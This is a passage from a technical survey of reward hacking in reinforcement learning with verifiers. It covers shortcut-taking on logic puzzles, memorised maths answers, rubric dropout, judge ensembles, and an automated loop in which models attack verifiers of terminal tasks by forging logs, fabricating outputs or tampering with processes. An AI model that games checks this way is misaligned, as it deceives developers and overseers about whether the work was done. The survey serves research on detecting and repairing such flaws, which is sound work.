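| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
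| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1% |

On the hardest puzzles, the original, weaker verifier would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers and 50% of GPT-5's, wrongly ranking GPT-5 nano above GPT-5.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, because the eight models they class as trained without it took none. The evidence is mixed. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano alone took almost three quarters of all the shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had a longer run of RLVR than OLMo-3, took 13, which fits their explanation, but this is only one pair of models. They also suggest that models may spend extra computation on finding shortcuts. GPT-5 mini did take more at higher effort, but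 its accuracy on the hardest puzzles also rose, from 8% to 44%.

Their training experiment is better evidence about what causes the shortcuts. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the renaming verifier. In the run with the original verifier, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. Then the original verifier's score kept climbing while the renaming verifier's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The released OLMo-3 7B had taken no shortcuts in the earlier test, so training with the flawed original verifier probably caused the shortcuts.

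Each condition had one run, on one logic benchmark. A gap near zero rules out only shortcuts based on names. If the policy had learned to describe every eastbound train in full, both verifiers would have accepted its answer, and the gap would still have been zero.

### New numbers in old maths problems

In mathematics, the equivalent of a memorised label is a memorised answer. Checking an answer against a key doesn't show whether the model remembered it or worked it out. Qwen2.5 models had probably seen MATH-500, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found strong signs that they had also seen problems from the 2024 AIME.

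*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) replaces the numbers in competition problems with variables. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1, which is 8. The template replaces each 1 with a, so the area becomes 8a². A model that has memorised the answer 8 is then wrong when a = 2, where the area is 32.

They drew up to five versions of each problem and calculated two scores. The loose score is the average accuracy over the versions, and the strict score gives credit only if the model solves all of them. The table shows some results for problems from the AMC 2023, an easier competition than the AIME.

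| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 96.4 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise the strict score, which exaggerates memorisation. A model that has memorised nothing and solves each version 80% of the time will get five in a row right only 33% of the time. On average, the strict scores of the six 7-billion-parameter models were 47.9% below their original scores on AMC 2023, 58.8% below on AIME 2024 and 72.9% below on AIME 2025. Their loose scores were only about 15%, 16% and 14% below. Most of the reported drop therefore comes from requiring several correct answers in a row.

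A lower loose score doesn't prove memorisation. Qwen2.5-32B came out in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME, yet its loose score on that competition was 21% below its original score (2.8 points, down from 3.5). That difference is well within the noise. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*.

The main drawback is the human work required. Yao and colleagues derived and checked every answer formula by hand, and they could turn only 86 of the 100 original problems into templates. Templates are much easier to write for school word problems. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses GSM-Symbolic, a generator that fills templates with new names and quantities and supplies the matching answer automatically.

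Even experts can get a template wrong for olympiad problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes templates that mathematicians are helping to prepare for 180 competition problems. Each has constraints on the inputs and a program that computes the answer. The published example asks for m + n, where m/n is a length in a triangle, written in lowest terms. The program only tries denominators below 1,000, so it returns a wrong answer when the sides are BC = 20, CA = 21 and AB = 9, which the stated constraints allow and which give a length of 160,000/29,609. The constraints also allow sides of 20, 30 and 9, which can't form a triangle. Unless the generator restricts the inputs further, a model that correctly solved a problem like the first would be marked wrong and would appear to have relied on a shortcut.

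### What a drop in accuracy means

Renaming exposed the shortcuts in the train puzzles but has little effect on maths scores. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) rewrote problems from the Putnam, an American competition for university students, and tested 18 models. New variable names lowered scores by a few points at most. Deeper rewrites, called kernel variants, lowered o3's accuracy from 51.5% to 38.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78.4% to 63.5%. One reason renaming has less effect here is that Helff and colleagues recheck an old answer, whereas in the Putnam test the model answers the renamed problem afresh and can reuse whatever it remembers if it recognises the problem.

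A drop in accuracy is harder to explain when the problem has been changed more deeply. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple changes, after which the original solution steps still work, from hard ones that require a different method. A model that applies the familiar method to a hard variant may have memorised the method without understanding when it applies, or the new problem may just be more difficult.

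Golikov and colleagues scramble the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, for instance by reversing the letters of each word or interleaving two problems, and tell the model how to undo the scrambling. A program can restore the original text exactly, so the answer stays the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mostly kept their accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, and open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. A model that reasons well can still fail to unscramble text, so a change that preserves the answer is not necessarily a fair test of how the model found it.

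A gentler way to vary a problem is to reword it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, gave each model 16 attempts at each of three paraphrases of 100 competition problems. Qwen3-8B solved 90% of the problems in at least one wording and 87% in all three. A DeepSeek-Math model trained with GRPO solved 45% in at least one wording and only 20% in all three, so 56% of the problems it solved in some wording were not solved in every wording. A weak model will produce such a figure by chance. If a model had a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, regardless of wording, 81% of the problems it solved in some wording would not be solved in all three. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause either, since the rate was 54% for a version of the same base model that Li and colleagues trained only on worked examples. Their full set of tests, which also included new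 numbers and translations, took 22,400 answers per model.

All of these studies use changed problems to test finished models. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) instead tries a form of training on changed problems, for questions about images. The usual reward for such questions multiplies a format check by a correctness check, so a correct answer in the wrong format gets no reward, and models overfit to the format of the prompts they train on. The proposed method scores format and correctness separately and trains the model to give consistent answers when the prompt changes.

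### Hiding part of the rubric

Names and numbers are harder to change in a rubric for medical advice. *Rubric Dropout*, from Scale AI, instead varies which criteria count. Many rubrics contain generic criteria such as "well-organized". If the training judge rewards every reply that opens with a bulleted summary under such a criterion, the policy can learn to open with one for every question.

At each training step, the software leaves a random share of a rubric's criteria, often 30% or 50%, out of the reward, but always keeps at least three. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging. Evaluation uses every criterion.

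The software must score all 16 replies to a prompt on the same criteria. Suppose two identical replies meet only the first three of six criteria. If the software scored one reply on the first three and the other on the last three, their rewards would be 1 and 0, and GRPO would treat the first reply as better.

On average, hiding criteria at random doesn't change which reply wins. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, a reply's expected lead over its group shrinks to (1 − f) times its lead on the full rubric, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes that scale. What dropout adds is noise:

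variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on each criterion

Two replies can both be 2 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion and the other because it is half a point ahead on each of four. With f = 50%, both have an expected lead of 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first reply and 0.5 for the second. A policy that relies on one trick therefore gets a noisier signal than one that improves broadly. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

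The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3 model, trained on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The table gives the average gold score on separate benchmarks between steps 400 and 600, when the policies had already begun to exploit the training judge.

| Model | Medicine: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
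|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropout raised the gold score by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Late in training without dropout, the science replies were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

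Stopping early would have worked better than dropout here. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, above the later averages for any dropout rate. A developer who can run a gold judge every 20 steps could keep the best version of the model, and dropout raises the best medicine score only slightly, to 31.5 at most. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

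The gains in medicine may also be partly luck. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but the 4-billion-parameter medical model had two runs with 50% dropout. One averaged 26.2, which is the score in the table. The other averaged 23.1, slightly below the score without dropout. Since two runs of the same method differed by 3.1 points, a gain of 1 or 2 points is weak evidence. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be luck.

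The 8-billion-parameter medical model did slightly worse with 60% dropout than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what makes a good reply.

### Dropping similar criteria together

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in small children, has 16 criteria, three of which concern the age after which the injury becomes rare. If the software hides one of those three, a response can still earn credit for the same sentence under the other two.

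If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, a given set of three disappears together 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. In practice, ordinary dropout removes a fixed number of criteria, and when it removes 8 of 16, the chance of losing all three is 10%. *Rubric Dropout* uses the term Block Dropout for dropping or keeping the three together, which raises the chance of losing them all to 50%.

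The software forms the blocks once, before training. A language model converts the text of each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software groups criteria whose lists are similar enough. Criteria with similar wording can still require different things. In a probability question about a die, one block combined "lists the six possible outcomes" with "uses correct terms", though a reply could easily do one without the other.

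Repetition among the criteria also makes ordinary dropout less effective. In a sample of science replies, hiding half the criteria removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria mostly led to the same verdicts. The estimate for blocks was about 30%.

In the main comparison, Block Dropout had a higher gold score than ordinary dropout for all three model sizes in both subjects, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, 25.9 against 23.1, came from the medical model that was run twice with each method, and it uses only the later pair of runs. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 against 25.1. The other five comparisons all favour Block Dropout, which is some evidence for it, but each rests on one run per method.

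### Which tasks allow a safe change

These techniques transfer only where there is a change known to preserve correctness. Such a change is easy to find in logic puzzles, because a train's name doesn't affect where it goes. Renaming should work equally well in other puzzles where the names are arbitrary, although Helff and colleagues tested only trains and left other kinds of reasoning as an open question.

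Somebody can vary a calculation problem if they have a formula or program that gives the new answer. Writing one takes a few minutes for a single school template, but for an olympiad problem it can amount to solving a more general version of the problem. Each template needs its own formula and its own limits on the inputs, so the work doesn't carry over to the next problem.

Verifying code usually requires a trusted solution, but some programs can be checked without one because the designer knows how their outputs on two related inputs should compare. A sorting program, for example, must return the same list when its input is reordered. This check alone would not catch a program that always returns an empty list, so the verifier would also have to check that the output contains the same items as the input.

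In medicine, a designer can't assume that a small change to a problem leaves the correct answer the same. The right advice shouldn't depend on the patient's name, but it may change completely if the patient is 3 years old instead of 30. Somebody with medical knowledge has to decide which details matter in each case.

Rubric Dropout avoids that work because it needs only a list of criteria, so the same procedure ran on medical and science questions without modification. But hiding a criterion can make the score wrong. If the hidden criterion penalises a dangerous drug recommendation, a reply that makes the recommendation can earn full marks at that step. Hiding criteria also doesn't correct a judge that misreads them. In medicine, the training judge credited the largest model with 40.4% of the criteria that the gold judge marked as unmet, and the figure was still 37.2% with 50% dropout.

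## Combining several verifiers

Rubric Dropout varied the criteria but used a single judge to apply them, so the judge's own mistakes remained. A developer can instead send the same work to several verifiers and combine their verdicts. This helps less the more often the verifiers are wrong about the same work.

### Rules for combining verdicts

Suppose three checks each accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 5% of correct ones. If their errors are independent and an answer must pass all three, a wrong answer gets through with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. A correct answer passes with probability 0.95³, so the combined verifier rejects 14.3% of correct answers. The table compares this rule with two others. In the last column, all three checks accept the same 5% of wrong answers, and the rest of their errors are independent.

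| Rule | False negatives | False positives, independent errors | False positives, 5 points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| All three must pass | 14.3% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Majority | 0.7% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Any one is enough | 0.01% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

No rule can bring the last column below 5%, because all three checks accept the same 5% of wrong answers. The strict rule also rejects 14.3% of correct answers, so its J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, is 0.81. J is 0.85 for a single check and 0.94 for a majority vote.

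Requiring all three checks to accept an answer works better than a majority vote if the policy learns to exploit one check. Suppose it finds a phrase that makes one check accept any answer, while the other two each independently accept 10% of wrong answers. Wrong answers containing the phrase then pass 1% of the time if all three checks must accept, but 19% of the time under a majority vote, which needs only one of the other two to accept. Neither rule helps if the phrase works on all three checks.

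Judges and reward models often return scores instead of verdicts. A developer can average the scores, but one member's large mistake can then decide the result. An answer scored 10, 1 and 1 averages 4 and beats an answer scored 3 by all three members. Taking the lowest score reverses that ranking but, like the strict rule, it lets one overly harsh member give a good answer a low combined score.

### The effective number of votes

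A standard formula from survey sampling measures how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. Suppose that the errors of n judges all have variance σ² and that every pair of judges has an error correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average error of m independent judges would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

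m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A panel is worth its full number of judges when the correlation r is 0, and only one judge when r is 1. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/r, so if r is 0.4, no panel can be worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Two similar datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, is the closest to a verifier's job because a judge picks the better of two answers, and it gave 2.0.

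All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would all be wrong on fewer than one item on average. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

The figure of two votes depends on what counts as an error. Kohli counts a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority of 100 human annotators, and chose equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement. When the annotators split almost evenly on an item, the minority label may be reasonable, but every judge that chose it is still counted as wrong. This raises the measured correlation between the judges' errors, so two votes may be an underestimate for tasks with clear answers.

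Judges also err together because some items are hard for all of them. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty for humans explains little of the correlation, but models may find different items hard than humans do. The cause of the shared errors matters less, though, to a developer who only wants to know whether a panel will catch a mistake.

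The panel was 72.0% accurate on the main dataset, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On the two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer would have to know which judge is best, and that changed from Qwen3-32B on the first dataset to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The average judge was only 67.5% accurate on the first, so a panel can still protect a developer from choosing a weak judge.

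### Correcting for shared errors

In Kohli's tests, changing the formula for combining scores did little to make up for correlation between judges. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and a standard method for estimating each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct labels, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

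Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *CARE*. Their method, also called CARE, assumes that each judge's score reflects both the answer's quality and hidden influences shared by several judges, such as a preference for long answers. It looks for patterns in how the scores vary together, treats the strongest common pattern as quality, and weights the judges accordingly. They report up to 26.8% less error than existing methods across 12 benchmarks.

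CARE needs quality to be the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. If the judges all respond more to length than to quality, CARE can treat length as quality, and the scores alone won't reveal the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this limit in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Suppose every answer's true quality were lower by some amount and every judge overrated it by the same additional amount. The scores would be unchanged, so no calculation on them could distinguish the two situations. CARE can use a small set of human ratings to tell them apart, which amounts to adding another kind of check.

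### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Two studies from 2023 tested ensembles while a model was optimising against them. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label which of two answers was better. They trained five smaller reward models on the same labelled data, each with a different random seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

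These ensembles picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. The large model rated the chosen answers up to about 30% higher with clean labels, and 75% higher with noisy ones, than those picked by one small reward model. With noisy labels, the plain average still led to overoptimisation, where quality falls as the search goes on, but the two cautious rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone slowed the decline, and they stopped it when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Stopping the decline with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

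The large model both supplied the labels and served as the ground truth, so a bias that all five small models learned from it could not count as an error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed that limitation for two of their three tasks by training on human preferences. To vary how different the ensemble members were, they also pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. Each ensemble combined five reward models, either all from the same pretrained model or one from each.

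Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data gave different scores to answers chosen by optimisation, especially if the models came from different pretrained models. They used the reward models to choose the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, then compared the chosen summaries with those of the original policy using a larger reward model. The larger model scored the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretrained model, and 90% for an ensemble from five. The order was similar in reinforcement learning, where the more varied ensembles showed the least reward hacking.

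Some errors survived in every ensemble because all the members made them:

- The assistant learned to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data had the list format, but after training about half of the policy's answers did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters that they had in common with the post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong.

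Human annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same way as one another when answers are far from their training data. The models in an ensemble may therefore agree on wrong scores for such answers, even if they disagree about borderline ones.

The studies also differ on the best rule for combining scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the average worked best or nearly best and that taking the worst score was generally inferior, although cautious rules did slightly better with their smaller reward models on one task. Cautious rules seem to help most when individual members are noisy, as they were when Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, but they don't correct an error that every member makes.

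### Averaging when a model searches for high scores

A policy under training doesn't produce random answers but moves towards those with high scores. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simpler case in which a generator writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. They split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. With J judges,

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance / J

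The error in a judge's score has a part shared with the other judges and a part individual to that judge. Adding judges reduces only the individual part. Disagreement between judges also comes only from that part, so a panel can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

When judges' average score is used to choose among K answers, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, provided that the judges have no constant bias and extreme errors are rare enough. Here v is the variance of the average error, or a slightly larger stand-in for it. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared, the bound for 32 answers is 2.63 with one judge, 2.04 with five and 1.86 with infinitely many. With five judges and 1,024 answers it is 2.88, so the larger search raises the bound by more than the four extra judges lowered it. Actual errors may grow more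 slowly than the bound.

Afrin and Shihab also tested five real reward models on school word problems, where a program could check the answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test questions. The answer with the highest average score across the five reward models was correct for 10% of the questions, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Across the search sizes they tried, five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other rule, including CARE and taking the worst score, clearly beat the plain average.

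The evidence for this small benefit comes from one task and one weak generator. The analysis does not cover a policy that changes during training, because the errors may then violate the bound's assumptions. This leaves a gap for panels of language-model judges, which, according to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had tested inside reinforcement learning.

### Repeated votes from one model

The simplest panel is one model asked several times. The judge in Rajan's test-repair procedure for code patches voted three times on each new test and still endorsed broken ones. The three readings share the same training and instructions, so voting can remove only the variation between them. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, three votes would be about as informative as 1.15 independent votes.

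In mathematics, a policy can vote on its own answers by treating the most common one as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Training makes the policy's answers more alike, so the votes become less independent.

For open-ended answers, a developer can at least use judges from different companies. The RewardBench result suggests that these judges are less independent than one would expect from the number of companies. The same caution applies when researchers use such a panel only to measure errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with three stronger judges.

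### A rule check with a reward model

Combining different kinds of verifier is more promising if one tends to avoid the other's mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers on 750 maths answers that are hard to check automatically. The best rule checker accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of correct ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM, at its most lenient setting, accepted 91.7% of correct answers and 46.4% of wrong ones.

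Neither simple rule for combining these two verifiers works well. If both must accept an answer, the combined verifier accepts at most 68.4% of correct answers, which is no better than the rule checker alone. If acceptance by either one is enough, it accepts 46.4% of wrong answers.

Tao and colleagues propose HERO, which uses the rule checker to divide a group of answers into accepted and rejected ones, and the reward model to rank the answers within each set. Rejected answers get rewards near 0, for instance from −0.05 to 0.05, and accepted answers get rewards near 1, for instance from 0.95 to 1.05. A persuasive wrong answer therefore can't outrank one that the rule accepts. HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

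The table gives average accuracy after training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 2,000 problems with each reward.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model | Rule check | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
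| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row. With a second model, OctoThinker-8B, it beat the better of the two single rewards by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The comparison has some weaknesses. GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check tests, and the reward model's scores on all four easy benchmarks are identical for hard and mixed training, which suggests a copying error.

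Some of the gains also come from ranking answers that receive the same verdict. When the rule rejects every answer to a question, a policy trained only on its verdicts learns nothing from that question, but HERO still ranks the answers. Ranking only the rejected answers raised accuracy on one hard-to-check benchmark from 62.2% to 68.4%, and ranking the accepted answers as well raised it to 73.2%.

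That ranking also gives the reward model more influence than you would expect from the narrow bands. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if every answer to a question is rejected, rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 produce advantages as large as rewards between 0 and 1 would. The policy then trains against the reward model alone and could learn to exploit it. Tao and colleagues measured accuracy, and their results don't show whether this happened in longer runs.

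Other combinations also limit when the weaker verifier is used. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which runs a small language model only when a rule checker rejects an answer. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, but its false-positive rate is unreported. In another study they review, the policy hacked a reward model for individual reasoning steps when that model supplied the whole reward, but not when it was used only for questions the policy had failed every time.

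A weak verifier can still be useful if it can't rule out answers on its own. Gupta and Joshi cite a study where a tool-based verifier was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Using its verdicts to weight the policy's own votes beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, while discarding the answers it rejected made results worse.

### Composite rewards in medical questions

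A composite reward adds or subtracts points for separate properties of an answer. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Bin Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) used one for multiple-choice medical questions. The model had to write its reasoning in a marked section and then choose an option, but some answers contained no real reasoning or put their reasoning outside that section.

The reward gives 1 point for the correct option in the correct format. It subtracts up to 0.5 points if the reasoning section closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and applies a second penalty if too many words come before that section. Since the parts are added together, a correct guess with no reasoning can still earn 0.5, more than the 0 for an honest wrong answer. Requiring every part to pass would remove that advantage, but it would also produce more false negatives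 when the phrase detector is wrong.

They trained two small models on 1,000 questions and tested each on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another. The table compares the share of answers with a violation in these models and in fine-tuned models without the penalties.

| Model | Same source, without penalties | With penalties | Other source, without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
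| Qwen2.5-3B | 23% | 5% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11% | 6% | 32% | 36% |

The effect of the penalties carried over to new questions for Qwen but not for Llama, whose increase from 32% to 36% is within the range of chance for 200 questions. Bin Tarek and Beheshti also counted violations with the same phrase and length checks that supplied the penalties, so a model that learned to avoid the stock phrases without reasoning better would appear to have improved. Human reviewers preferred the penalised Llama model's answers, but they compared it with the model before any fine-tuning, so their preference doesn't show that the penalties helped.

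These checks make different errors from the answer key, but they only test form. A fluent, false explanation in the right section that ends with the right option would earn full marks.

### Variety or number

Under the formula for effective votes, a panel that already has several judges gains more from variety than from extra members. Increasing Kohli's panel from nine judges to 900, with the same correlation, would raise its value only from 2.2 effective votes to 2.6. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would raise the value of the original nine to 3.5.

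Eisenstein and colleagues ran what is still the most direct experimental test of variety, because they changed how varied the ensemble was while keeping it at five reward models. Using five similar reward models instead of one added 2.0 percentage points to the preference rate for Reddit summaries, and making the five more varied added another 2.7. The difference between those gains is small, and even the more varied ensembles rewarded lists and long summaries.

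HERO's results are consistent with the claim but don't isolate the effect of variety, because Tao and colleagues did not compare it with an equally elaborate combination of two reward models. Variety also doesn't make up for inaccuracy. A random verdict is independent of every other verifier's errors, but adding it to a panel makes the majority less reliable. The value of a new verifier depends on whether it catches mistakes that the others miss, which is hard to predict from which companies built them. A developer can test this by collecting wrong answers that the existing verifiers accept and measuring how many the new one rejects.

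Code allows the widest range of checks. A developer can run tests, compare outputs with those of a trusted program, measure speed from outside the process and ask a judge to read the source. In mathematics, an answer key, a formal proof and a reward model can all help check the same solution, though many problems lack one of the first two. Medical multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but the key doesn't test the reasoning.

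Open-ended advice has the fewest independent verifiers to combine. Programs can check only parts of it, and language models with overlapping errors usually judge the rest. For medical advice, an occasional review by a clinician would add a different kind of check, but a clinician can't grade the thousands of answers in a training run.

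## Automated search for exploits, followed by repair

A developer who doesn't know what incorrect work a verifier accepts can have a model search for it. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues built this search into a loop in which one model attacks the verifier, a second repairs it, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that correct work still passes. Zeng and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, published a more careful version in October. The maintainers of Terminal Bench have adopted an earlier version to audit their tasks. The loop doesn't need a list of known exploits, but it can repair only the flaws its attacker finds.

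### One round of attack and repair

Zeng and colleagues first isolate the verifier and then run up to 15 rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. An attacker reads the task, the verifier's source code and the output specification. It has three attempts to earn the full reward without doing the task.
2. If an attempt earns the reward, a judge decides whether it was a hack or a genuine solution.
3. If it was a hack, a fixer reads the record of the attack and some known correct solutions, then edits the verifier, the environment or the output specification.
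4. A reviewing model compares the versions before and after the patch. It blocks the patch if a meaningful check has disappeared or the task now requires something different.
5. The software replays every stored correct solution, and all of them must pass.
6. A solver that has seen neither the verifier's code nor a solution attempts the task. If it passes, the software keeps the patch and adds the new solution to the stored ones.

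When a patch fails one of the last three steps, the fixer receives the reason and can revise the patch. In the simpler June version, a patch had to pass only one attempt by a solver.

A SETA task shows why one repair is rarely enough. The task is to write a program that shuts down a group of worker processes properly. The first attack forged log entries, so the fixer made the verifier observe the processes directly. Later attacks tampered with the workers or imitated them, until the fourth repair removed the submitted program's permission to change the workers. The next three attacks failed and the loop ended. Claude Opus 5, which had read the verifier's code, succeeded in all three of its attacks before these repairs and in none afterwards.

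Three failed attacks are weak evidence that no exploit remains. If an exploit works one time in five, three attempts will all fail about half the time. Zeng and colleagues describe the result as an empirical stopping point, not a security guarantee.

### How many terminal tasks are hackable

Both studies draw on an audit that Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Terminal Wrench*. They took command-line tasks from five collections and told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the verifiers without solving the tasks. The models could not see the verifiers' code. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 candidate tasks, and further attacks and checks confirmed 331 of them as hackable.

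All three publications report the same 3,632 successful hacks, but they count hackable tasks differently.

| Publication | Hackable tasks | From SETA | From the Terminal Bench family | In Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 331 of 1,860 (18%) | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 323 of 1,968 (16%) | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 409 of 1,860 (22%) | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

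The total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in two collections, but this explains only about one percentage point of the difference between 16% and 22%. The rest comes from the Terminal Bench family, where the number of hackable tasks rose from 85 to 171 while the SETA figure stayed the same. A looser definition of a hackable task could explain this rise, and the 22% does not show that the problem has worsened since June.

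These counts include only what three models found, so the true number is probably higher. They also come from an older release. Roth and colleagues used Terminal Bench 2.1, in which the maintainers had revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

About 62% of the hacks passed the tests with a program that did no real work, and 29% fabricated the expected output. Some hacks fall into more than one category. Bercovich and colleagues note that the exploits are specific to each task rather than to the software that runs the tests, which makes them harder to patch.

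### Results against attackers that can read the verifier

The table shows how often verifier-aware attacks succeeded after isolation alone and at the end of the loop. Zeng and colleagues ran the loop with weaker models: GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6 Terra on KernelBench.

| Benchmark | Attacks by Claude Opus 5 | Attacks by GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Benign solve rate, Opus 5 |
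|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 96.1% → 63.1% | 89.9% → 49.3% | 78.4% → 40.2% | 94.4% → 91.2% |
| KernelBench | 92.5% → 81.1% | 96.9% → 62.9% | 74.2% → 44.0% | 100.0% → 98.1% |
| SETA | 95.1% → 74.2% | 86.5% → 66.2% | 86.7% → 71.8% | 96.3% → 90.3% |

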